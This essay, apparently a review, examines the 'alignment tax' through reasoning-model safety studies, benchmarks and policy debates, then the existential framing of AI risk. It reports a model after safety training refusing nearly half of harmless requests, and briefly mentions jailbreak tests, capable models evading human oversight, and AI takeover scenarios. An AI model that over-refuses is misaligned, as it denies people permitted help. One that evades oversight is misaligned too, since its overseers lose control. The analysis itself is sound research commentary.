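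Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can interfere with it. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. They trained each one on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One version of the training, DirectRefusal, used the same short thought followed by a refusal in every example, while the other, SafeChain, used examples with long reasoning.

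The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions, followed by the share of harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.6% / 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.9% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

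DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but much less accurate. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, the accuracy of s1.1-32B fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, a performance tax of 49%. Its final accuracy was below the 40.8% that the base model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain's tax on the same model was only 11%, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. LIMO-32B had the worst trade-off, since SafeChain lowered its accuracy by eight points without making it any safer.

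These sessions took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight powerful chips, so the development and time taxes were close to zero. The performance tax was nearly half, so a company that counted only money and delay would have missed almost all of the damage.

Huang and colleagues think the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, their safety training included no mathematics or other reasoning exercises, and OpenAI's experience suggests that mixing in such material would have helped. The 49% is better explained by their crude method than by safety training in general.

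*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but researchers are still trying to settle whether the loss is inevitable. It reports that model merging, which combines a model's parameters from before and after alignment, did best in an earlier comparison of remedies, though some loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists other remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off. But Huang and colleagues' shortest examples did the most damage, so length can't be the whole explanation.

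*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, reporting that its method succeeds in "effectively eliminating the safety tax". It defines the tax as the drop in average reasoning performance, in points, and counts any improvement as zero tax. The method trains a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step it works out two adjustments to the parameters, one that improves safety and one that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning.

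In a model with only two parameters, for example, safety training might raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1, while reasoning training would raise the second. The method keeps safety training's change to the first parameter and drops its change to the second. In general, if *g*ₛ is the safety direction, *g*ᵣ the reasoning direction and their inner product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative, the new safety direction is *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²)*g*ᵣ. This protects reasoning only to a first approximation. Real training steps are large enough for small errors to build up, so the proof puts a limit on the tax but doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

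Sun and colleagues tested the method on small versions of DeepSeek's R1, using five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The average score rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the one with 14 billion. Five competing methods lowered the largest model's score by between 0.8 and 9.0 points. Their method is a real improvement on these, although scores on some individual tests fell. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a performance tax of 15%.

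The definition also leaves out over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they look dangerous. Safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on such requests from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when Sun and colleagues added training meant to prevent over-refusal. The safety scores reported alongside the reasoning results match those of the version without the added training. The model with almost no measured tax therefore seems to be the one that refused nearly half of these requests, which its users would surely count as lost performance.

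## Whether the word "tax" misdirects research

Calling the cost of alignment a tax suggests that safety is a separate addition to a product that would work just as well without it, since a tax is a charge on top of a price. It also suggests that alignment always costs developers something and gives them nothing in particular in return, since taxes pay for things that everyone shares. LessWrong warns only that the term may lead readers to think of money and forget about developers' time, computing and lost performance.

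The assumption about who pays is partly right. A company that prevents a disaster also benefits its competitors, and governments usually fund that sort of good with taxes. The other assumptions are more doubtful, since OpenAI's contractors much preferred the model that had gone through alignment training. Critics of the word "tax" worry that researchers who think of safety this way will choose the wrong work.

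### The choices that follow

If safety is a tax, an obvious aim for researchers is to reduce it, as Christiano recommended. They may also reject a promising method because its tax is too high. In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, the blogger beren (2023) complains that people dismiss almost any method that limits what a system can do, on the grounds that developers will either refuse to use it or lose to competitors who don't use it.

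But limits can make a system worth buying. A model that has only learned to predict text can produce a much wider range of writing than a chatbot, but customers want the small part of that range that is useful to them. Other limits would cost almost nothing. In some stories of AI catastrophe, for example, the system plans billions of years ahead, which no company today would pay for.

beren argues less convincingly that companies could accept small alignment taxes because the market for advanced AI would be inefficient, and the rivalry between Google and OpenAI would soon settle into a "cosy and slow oligopoly". DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did, which suggests a faster market than that. beren also calls on governments to make every company bear the tax, which would work even in a fast market, at least among companies covered by the same rules.

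The search for safety methods that sacrifice little usefulness makes most sense if developers will give up only a roughly fixed amount of usefulness for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines a model in which a developer has such a limit and picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. A method that sacrifices less usefulness then leaves room for other measures. But developers don't necessarily choose this way. If a company adopts a measure because a regulator demands it, for example, reducing the usefulness lost may not make anyone safer.

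Some researchers also avoid safety work that might make AI more capable. The tax metaphor doesn't imply that they should, unless they also believe that faster progress is dangerous, for example because it leaves less time to solve alignment.

### The case for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), Cameron Berg and co-authors argue that it would be even better for alignment to make systems more capable than for it to have no tax, because then even a company that cared nothing about safety would have to align its systems to keep up with competitors. Berg and co-authors consider this the most practical hope, since they think nothing will stop the commercial push towards more powerful AI.

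Berg and co-authors' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT. It began as an alignment method, and the major laboratories now use it largely because it makes better products. They quote Anthropic researchers who reported in 2022 that such training improved large models, while models with fewer than about ten billion parameters lost some capability.

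They also cite OpenAI's o1, which did four times better on a test of how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards. They credit this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. However, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way, so the example shows only that safety and capability can rise together.

The argument grew partly out of a survey by AE Studio, where Berg works. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They also greatly overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capability work.

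AE Studio recruited the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. One critic, who abandoned the questionnaire because of its length, expected it to attract mostly junior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Two respondents found the questions about capability unclear.

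The bigger problem is that a researcher can think it acceptable to do both kinds of work and still believe that the alignment tax is high. AE Studio itself interpreted the answers to mean that researchers expect capabilities to advance so fast that alignment work will hardly add to the speed. More than 60% of the sample also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would be surprising if they expected the market to reward safety. The survey is good evidence that these researchers tolerate work with a capability benefit, but it provides very little evidence about whether the tax is negative.

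### Alignment as clean energy

In February 2025 AE Studio adapted the argument for policymakers in Washington, some of whom associated "safety" with delays and lost market share. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* compares alignment with solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Georgetown, a traditionally conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable energy in 2015 because it expected lower and steadier costs. Alignment might likewise become the competitive choice once customers pay for reliability.

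AE Studio wanted the government to offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods. It also suggested that computing centres on federal land set aside part of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. AE Studio does alignment research and says it needs government and industry support to expand, so it could benefit from these policies.

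The history of solar power fits the tax metaphor better than AE Studio suggests. Solar was expensive for decades and became cheap partly because governments supported it, so somebody paid the tax. Buyers can also check fairly easily that a solar panel produces electricity without burning coal, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a very capable AI system is safe.

The post lists ten studies in which alignment methods supposedly improved performance. They vary a lot:

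- In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating correct ones. With only about 50,000 examples, it matched the mathematical reasoning of models trained on far more data.
- Another found that model merging kept most of the original ability, which is a low tax rather than a negative one.
- A third let a model generate, recombine and refine its answers to planning problems. It solved many more of them, but it's hard to see what this has to do with safety.

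A commenter asked whether companies would claim the proposed subsidies for ordinary capability research. The clean-energy comparison could also misdirect research, because choosing projects for being "capability-friendly" would favour problems with a commercial payoff. AE Studio concedes that methods like those on its list are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight.

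### Three meanings of the tax

In the most useful reply to Berg and co-authors, a commenter separated three things that people call the alignment tax. Two of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The figures below are invented.

| Meaning | Example | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| How much harder the easiest safe transformative AI is to build than the easiest dangerous one | $150 billion against $100 billion | $50 billion |
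| How much harder the transformative AI that people are likely to build would be if it were safe, compared with what they are likely to build in general | $160 billion against $130 billion | $30 billion |
| How much usefulness AI loses, on average, to effort spent on alignment | Training that costs $10 million and adds $50 million in sales | −$40 million |

A laboratory could profit from alignment work every year and still find that a safe transformative system costs 50% more than a dangerous one. So Berg and co-authors are right if they mean alignment's effect on usefulness, but their critics can still be right about transformative AI. Berg and co-authors accepted this in their reply and said they wanted methods that by their nature improve safety and capability together, so that companies would choose them over methods that improve capability alone. We don't yet know whether such methods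 exist for transformative AI. RLHF can't settle the question, because even Berg and co-authors doubt that it will work for much more capable systems.

Even for today's products, the alignment tax may not be negative. Berg and co-authors compare GPT-4 with its version before RLHF, but another commenter pointed out that a company could also produce an unaligned model by using RLHF to make it helpful without rewarding it for being harmless. The commenter doubted that leaving out that reward would make the model less capable.

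Suppose the original model scores 50 for usefulness, the helpful model 82, and the helpful and harmless one 80. RLHF has raised the score by 30 points overall, although the harmlessness training lowered it by two. The tax is −30 if "alignment" includes being helpful, as it usually does, and 2 if it means only avoiding harm. Much of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means, though a company deciding whether to drop the harmlessness training would care about the two points.

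A company also has to consider what else the money could buy. If $10 million of alignment work raises a test score by two points and the same sum spent on ordinary training would raise it by three, choosing alignment still leaves the score one point lower than ordinary training would have.

### Trade-offs that remain

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that some trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable. Testing a model before release helps its developers understand it, but beyond a certain point more testing mainly takes people and computing power away from the next model. Having a person approve each of a system's plans is safer but slower. A system with money and unrestricted internet access can do more, but it can also do more damage if its alignment fails.

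*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues more generally that for almost any system that achieves a goal safely, there is another that achieves more of it unsafely. In one sense this has to be true, because safe designs are a subset of all designs. The most capable safe design can't be more capable than the most capable design overall, so the tax can't be less than zero. But developers don't know what the most capable design is, so they gain if alignment research leads them to a better design than they would otherwise have found. Berg and co-authors also accept that a better method doesn't remove trade-offs, because a developer could still give up some of the new safety for extra performance.

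Byrnes likes the word "tax" because he thinks it encourages researchers to ask how large a trade-off is, when too often they reject a proposal for involving any trade-off at all. He would discard a proposal only if some plans remained out of a safe AI's reach however much time and money it had, and if the safe AI was also too weak to do advanced alignment research. His complaint is much the same as beren's, but beren thinks the idea of a tax encourages these dismissals.

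One reader objected that the size of the tax is secondary, because governments mainly need safety measures they can enforce. Byrnes replied that size matters even with good enforcement, since more people will evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax. The reader then said the word "tax" undermined Byrnes's own case. In American and British politics, people who want to stop a government from doing something often call it a tax, while supporters may call the same thing enforcement.

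### When capability work passes for safety

If researchers get credit for work that improves safety and capability together, they may also get credit for work that improves only capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks, or standard tests, that people use to measure safety. Their main analysis worked as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale.
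2. They calculated the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

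For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
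| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers PhD-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
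| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model. QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. But Huang and colleagues used GPQA to measure the capability lost in safety training, and Abiri used Chatbot Arena to measure America's lead over China. The same score can therefore be treated as evidence of safety in one argument and of capability in another.

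The choice of formula can also mislead. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy, and the second is overconfident. Yet the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

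Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. They give no data on how common any of these is, but they do give one example of misuse. Google DeepMind reported results on a set of bias questions as a measure of safety, although the questions' designers had included that set only as a comparison and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

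A high correlation suggests that larger models will improve on the property anyway, so Ren and colleagues would have safety researchers work on something else, though the property may still be important. The correlations compare different models, not the same model before and after training, so they don't show that a particular method failed to make a model safer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues want people to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

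Later work has found other problems with safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, while tests labelled as measuring refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero. Each label may cover several different things, so the tests are not necessarily bad, but a company could choose the one that makes its model look best. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines tests of AI agents and cites a check of 12 models in which four agent-safety tests also agreed poorly.

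Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety tests whose scores don't correlate with capability. This would push researchers in nearly the opposite direction from AE Studio's proposals. They would work on problems that bigger models won't solve and that companies may have little commercial reason to work on, which are the problems the tax metaphor fits best.

### Evidence that the word changed anyone's work

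The claim that the word "tax" misdirects research is supported only by argument. No one in this debate identifies a grant, a hiring decision or a cancelled project that would have gone differently if researchers had used another word. Researchers might also reject expensive methods even if no one called the expense a tax, because companies may refuse to use them.

AE Studio's survey comes closest to evidence about researchers' choices. If researchers wrongly expect their colleagues to disapprove of work that also raises capability, some may avoid projects that most of the field would accept. But AE Studio didn't ask whether anyone had dropped a project for this reason, or whether thinking of alignment as a tax had contributed.

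## Existential framing: its adoption and the case for and against it

Few people outside AI research have heard of an alignment tax, but the warning that AI could wipe out humanity has reached heads of government. This existential framing entered official speeches in 2023 and became less prominent in 2025. By September 2026, pollsters and Washington think tanks were again discussing extinction. The case for the framing starts with a calculation of expected deaths, which depends on a probability nobody can measure well.

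### From Bostrom to the 2023 statement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning its outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

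A conventional world war falls outside this category because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom added that an endurable disaster may still be horrible. But anyone who reads his categories as a ranking will treat extinction as worse than every atrocity in history. He pointed out that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which can't work for a disaster that nobody survives.

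By probability he meant the best current estimate, even if it later proves wrong. The first atomic test therefore counted as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, which we now know was impossible. By this definition, people can correctly call something an existential risk on very little evidence.

Bostrom listed sudden ways humanity could go extinct in rough order of likelihood. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process.

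Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recall in *AI going rogue?* that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and that Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" the same year. Institutions that study existential risk also attracted philanthropic funding, which *Democratising Risk*, a critical chapter on the field, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

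One stated purpose was to create "common knowledge". Many experts may have been privately worried without knowing how many of their colleagues were too, and a public list of names lets everyone find out at once.

In Entman's terms, the statement is an incomplete frame. It defines a problem but names no cause, blames nobody and proposes no remedy beyond making the problem a priority. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, because the head of an AI company could sign without accepting responsibility for the danger or promising to do anything about it.

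The comparison with nuclear war implies that the remedy is international cooperation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and that AI needed the same level of effort. But governments built the nuclear arsenals and could negotiate over them directly, while private companies build the most advanced AI. The comparison with pandemics also stretches the word "extinction", since most pandemics would be endurable by Bostrom's test.

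### What came after the statement, and what it caused

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched an AI safety institute, the world's first with public backing according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. In 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

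All of this followed the extinction statement, but the evidence that the statement or the wider frame caused it varies.

| Event | Link to extinction warnings | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech | She repeated the statement's words | The EU was already negotiating its AI law |
| Bletchley summit | It came five months later, but its declaration speaks of "catastrophic" harm and not of extinction | The success of ChatGPT; Britain's wish to lead on AI |
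| British institute | It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, before the statement | The same |
| American institute and its testing agreements | They came after the statement | Worries about weapons and cyberattacks; companies' wish to look responsible |
| California's SB 1047 | The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill | Concern about nearer harms |

The speech and the bill are the clearest cases, because the speech's wording matches the statement's and the organisation behind the statement helped to write the bill. The British taskforce predates the statement, so the statement did not start the process that led to the institute, though earlier warnings of the same kind, such as the pause letter of March 2023, may have contributed. Extinction warnings probably made the summit and the institutes easier to justify, but without records of how ministers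 decided, we can't tell whether governments would have done much the same out of concern about weapons alone.

Claims of influence can also be exaggerated. Bareis and colleagues credit the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign against SB 1047, and Thiel regards warnings about existential risk as a path to tyranny.

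### New names, new remits

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

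Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and was to work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

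In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The new center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for malign foreign influence through rivals' AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports.

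Much of the work continued after the renaming. The center stayed within the standards agency NIST, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) says it kept its role in guidance, testing and evaluation. An advocacy group quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

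So both remits still cover catastrophe despite the retreat from "safety", since both lists include biological weapons. Neither list includes loss of human control, though the lists are only examples. "Demonstrable" is also an awkward test for that danger, because nobody could demonstrate it until it was too late. The British institute did lose its work on bias, but that work had little to do with extinction.

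By September 2026, the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence was again under public debate. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* brought together scholars from across the think tank. Amid new calls to pace AI development, Politico's pollsters asked Americans whether they would slow it down to reduce the risk to humanity.

### The arithmetic of extinction

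People who use the existential frame often multiply the number of people who would die by the probability of the disaster. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. At 0.01%, the figure is 800,000. People who work on AI risk call their own estimate of the probability "p(doom)", though they don't always agree on what counts as doom or by when it would have to happen.

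Whether the size of the probability matters depends on what a government wants to do with it. Suppose two measures would each reduce the risk by a tenth. One is a testing and research programme that costs $10 billion, and the other is a long halt to AI development that costs the economy $10 trillion. (All these figures are invented.)

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented: programme | Cost per death prevented: halt |
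|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | $1,250 | $1.25 million |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $125,000 | $125 million |
| 0.0001% | 800 | $12.5 million | $12.5 billion |

American regulators commonly value a prevented death at a little over $10 million. By that standard, the programme is well worth its cost if the risk is 1% or 0.01%, and becomes doubtful only at one in a million. The halt is worthwhile at 1% but far too expensive at 0.01%. An official who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 0.01% could therefore still support the programme, but wouldn't know whether to support the halt. The assumption that each measure would cut the risk by a tenth may be the weakest, because nobody knows how much either would reduce the risk, or whether it might increase it.

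The totals become far larger if one also counts people who might live in the future. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's estimate that extinction would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, compared with 80 if one counts only people alive today.

Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because future people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger. If other dangers brought a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. At 10 billion lives a century, that would be 50 billion lives, not ten million billion. However, people can worry about extinction without counting future people, and the 2023 statement doesn't mention them.

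### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine the three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability:

1. From similar cases. Car insurers can look at the accident records of comparable drivers, but there are no comparable cases of AI extinction. The extinction of animals or the industrial revolution tells us almost nothing about whether people will build superintelligence and lose control of it.
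2. From a theory. Astronomers can work out how often huge asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small ones that do. No such model exists for AI, because the outcome depends on technology and politics as well as physics.
3. From personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

A trend line for deaths that AI has already caused doesn't help estimate existential risk from AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that it would give a very low probability, but only for today's technology, not for the systems people fear.

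Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. Those probabilities equate to about 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

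A forecaster's record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But very few events are that unlikely, and the error barely affects the Brier score on each one, so it would take around a trillion forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better.

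They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Officials may not grasp what the estimates mean. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which implies 1.2 billion expected deaths.

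Their deepest objection is that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, and a guess doesn't qualify. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

### Replies to the objection

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, nobody can be sure that the risk is negligible, and policies should also make sense if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is a forecast of the kind they distrust, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

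They would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle in a democracy, but it is just as reasonable to put the burden on companies whose mistakes might be irreversible, and the evidence can't show which principle is right.

People who decide how to respond to a danger also assume some probability, even if they refuse to state it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is behaving as if the danger were tiny, and stating a number at least lets others challenge that assumption.

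Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single P(doom) number with two, "belief" and "plausibility". If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you can be sure of only one star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

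Suppose an expert says that p(doom) is 25%. The expert may have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three quarters against. Or the evidence may be very weak, with 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Both cases produce 25%, because a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe. But in the second case, belief in catastrophe is only 0.1%, while its plausibility is 99.7%.

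Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side, which takes little effort and would make ignorance much harder to hide. The answer wouldn't tell them how much to spend, because in the second case the expected deaths could be anywhere from 8 million to almost 8 billion.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised a problem that better numbers may not solve. We can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody does anything, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. A forecast of what happens "without safety work" therefore describes a world that is unlikely to exist. Forecasters could avoid this problem by estimating the risk with and without a particular measure, which is also the comparison policymakers need.

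### Danger as advertising

Some people immediately suspected that extinction warnings were a sales pitch. On the day of the statement, the Los Angeles Times ran *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and asked in the same headline whether the warning was "a marketing ploy". A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Bareis and colleagues think that companies use talk of uncontrollable AI to gain attention and raise their value.

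Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that the firms calling for safety rules could benefit from them, since the rules would make it harder for newcomers to compete. He thinks visions of paradise and apocalypse both help sell AI products and policies.

These critics identify a motive, but it can't explain the whole movement. Bostrom was writing about badly programmed superintelligence long before companies were selling chatbots, and the statement's signatories include a climate scientist, a former president of Estonia and many professors. Meta had the same commercial reasons to advertise its technology, yet its leaders did not sign.

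The companies' later behaviour fits the theory poorly. If they had wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they would probably have welcomed such rules in 2025, but OpenAI warned against a "patchwork" of regulation and Google asked for federal law to override the states. Lindsay illustrates the hype by quoting Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman promising abundance, so optimism seems to sell AI at least as well as fear does. A warning can also be true even if it serves a company's interests, though the chief executives' statements deserve less weight than those of people who have nothing to gain.

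### Apocalypse and emergency powers

Lindsay compares talk of superintelligence to religious prophecy of the end times. More practically, he objects to "securitization", meaning the exaggeration of a threat for the benefit of the people who deal with it. In cybersecurity, for example, warnings of catastrophic cyberwar drew attention away from espionage, which is less dramatic but much more common. He expects something similar with AI, where armed forces may neglect ordinary problems such as officers who trust automated advice too much. Bareis and colleagues argue that stories of a sudden takeover also make people feel they have only a short time to act.

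Existential framing raises the fear that governments will use an emergency to take powers they would not otherwise get. According to Lindsay, Thiel claims that existential stories about AI and climate change prepare the way for global tyranny. Thiel has a point about the most drastic proposals. Yudkowsky, whom Lindsay quotes, wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, and enforcing it would require monitoring data centres in every country.

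So far, however, extinction warnings have given governments very little emergency power. The British and American institutes can't force a company to hand over a model or stop a release, and SB 1047, which would have imposed legal duties, never became law. Thiel, who co-founded the defence contractor Palantir, offers a remedy that Lindsay describes as AI-enabled surveillance states and military competition, so opposing the existential frame doesn't protect against an overly powerful state.

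Existential framing can even encourage racing. In the scenario "AI 2027", which Lindsay quotes, American officials see the danger of AI going rogue but continue because they expect to "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop. A person who fears extinction may want either to ban AI or to win the race.

Nuclear history offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and cause worldwide famine and human extinction. The New York Review of Books, in a passing remark, credits this scenario with helping persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate arms reductions. Both leaders had other reasons to negotiate, but the outcome was ordinary diplomacy.

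### Safety researchers against ethics researchers

People who study bias, surveillance and corporate power in AI have often been hostile to people who study extinction risk. The two groups disagree about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which experiments can test, and about whose ideas and interests the extinction frame serves.

Bareis and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres, who trace the existential frame to a "TESCREAL bundle" of ideologies. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Bareis and colleagues also borrow the phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of our actual ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as insular and think a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

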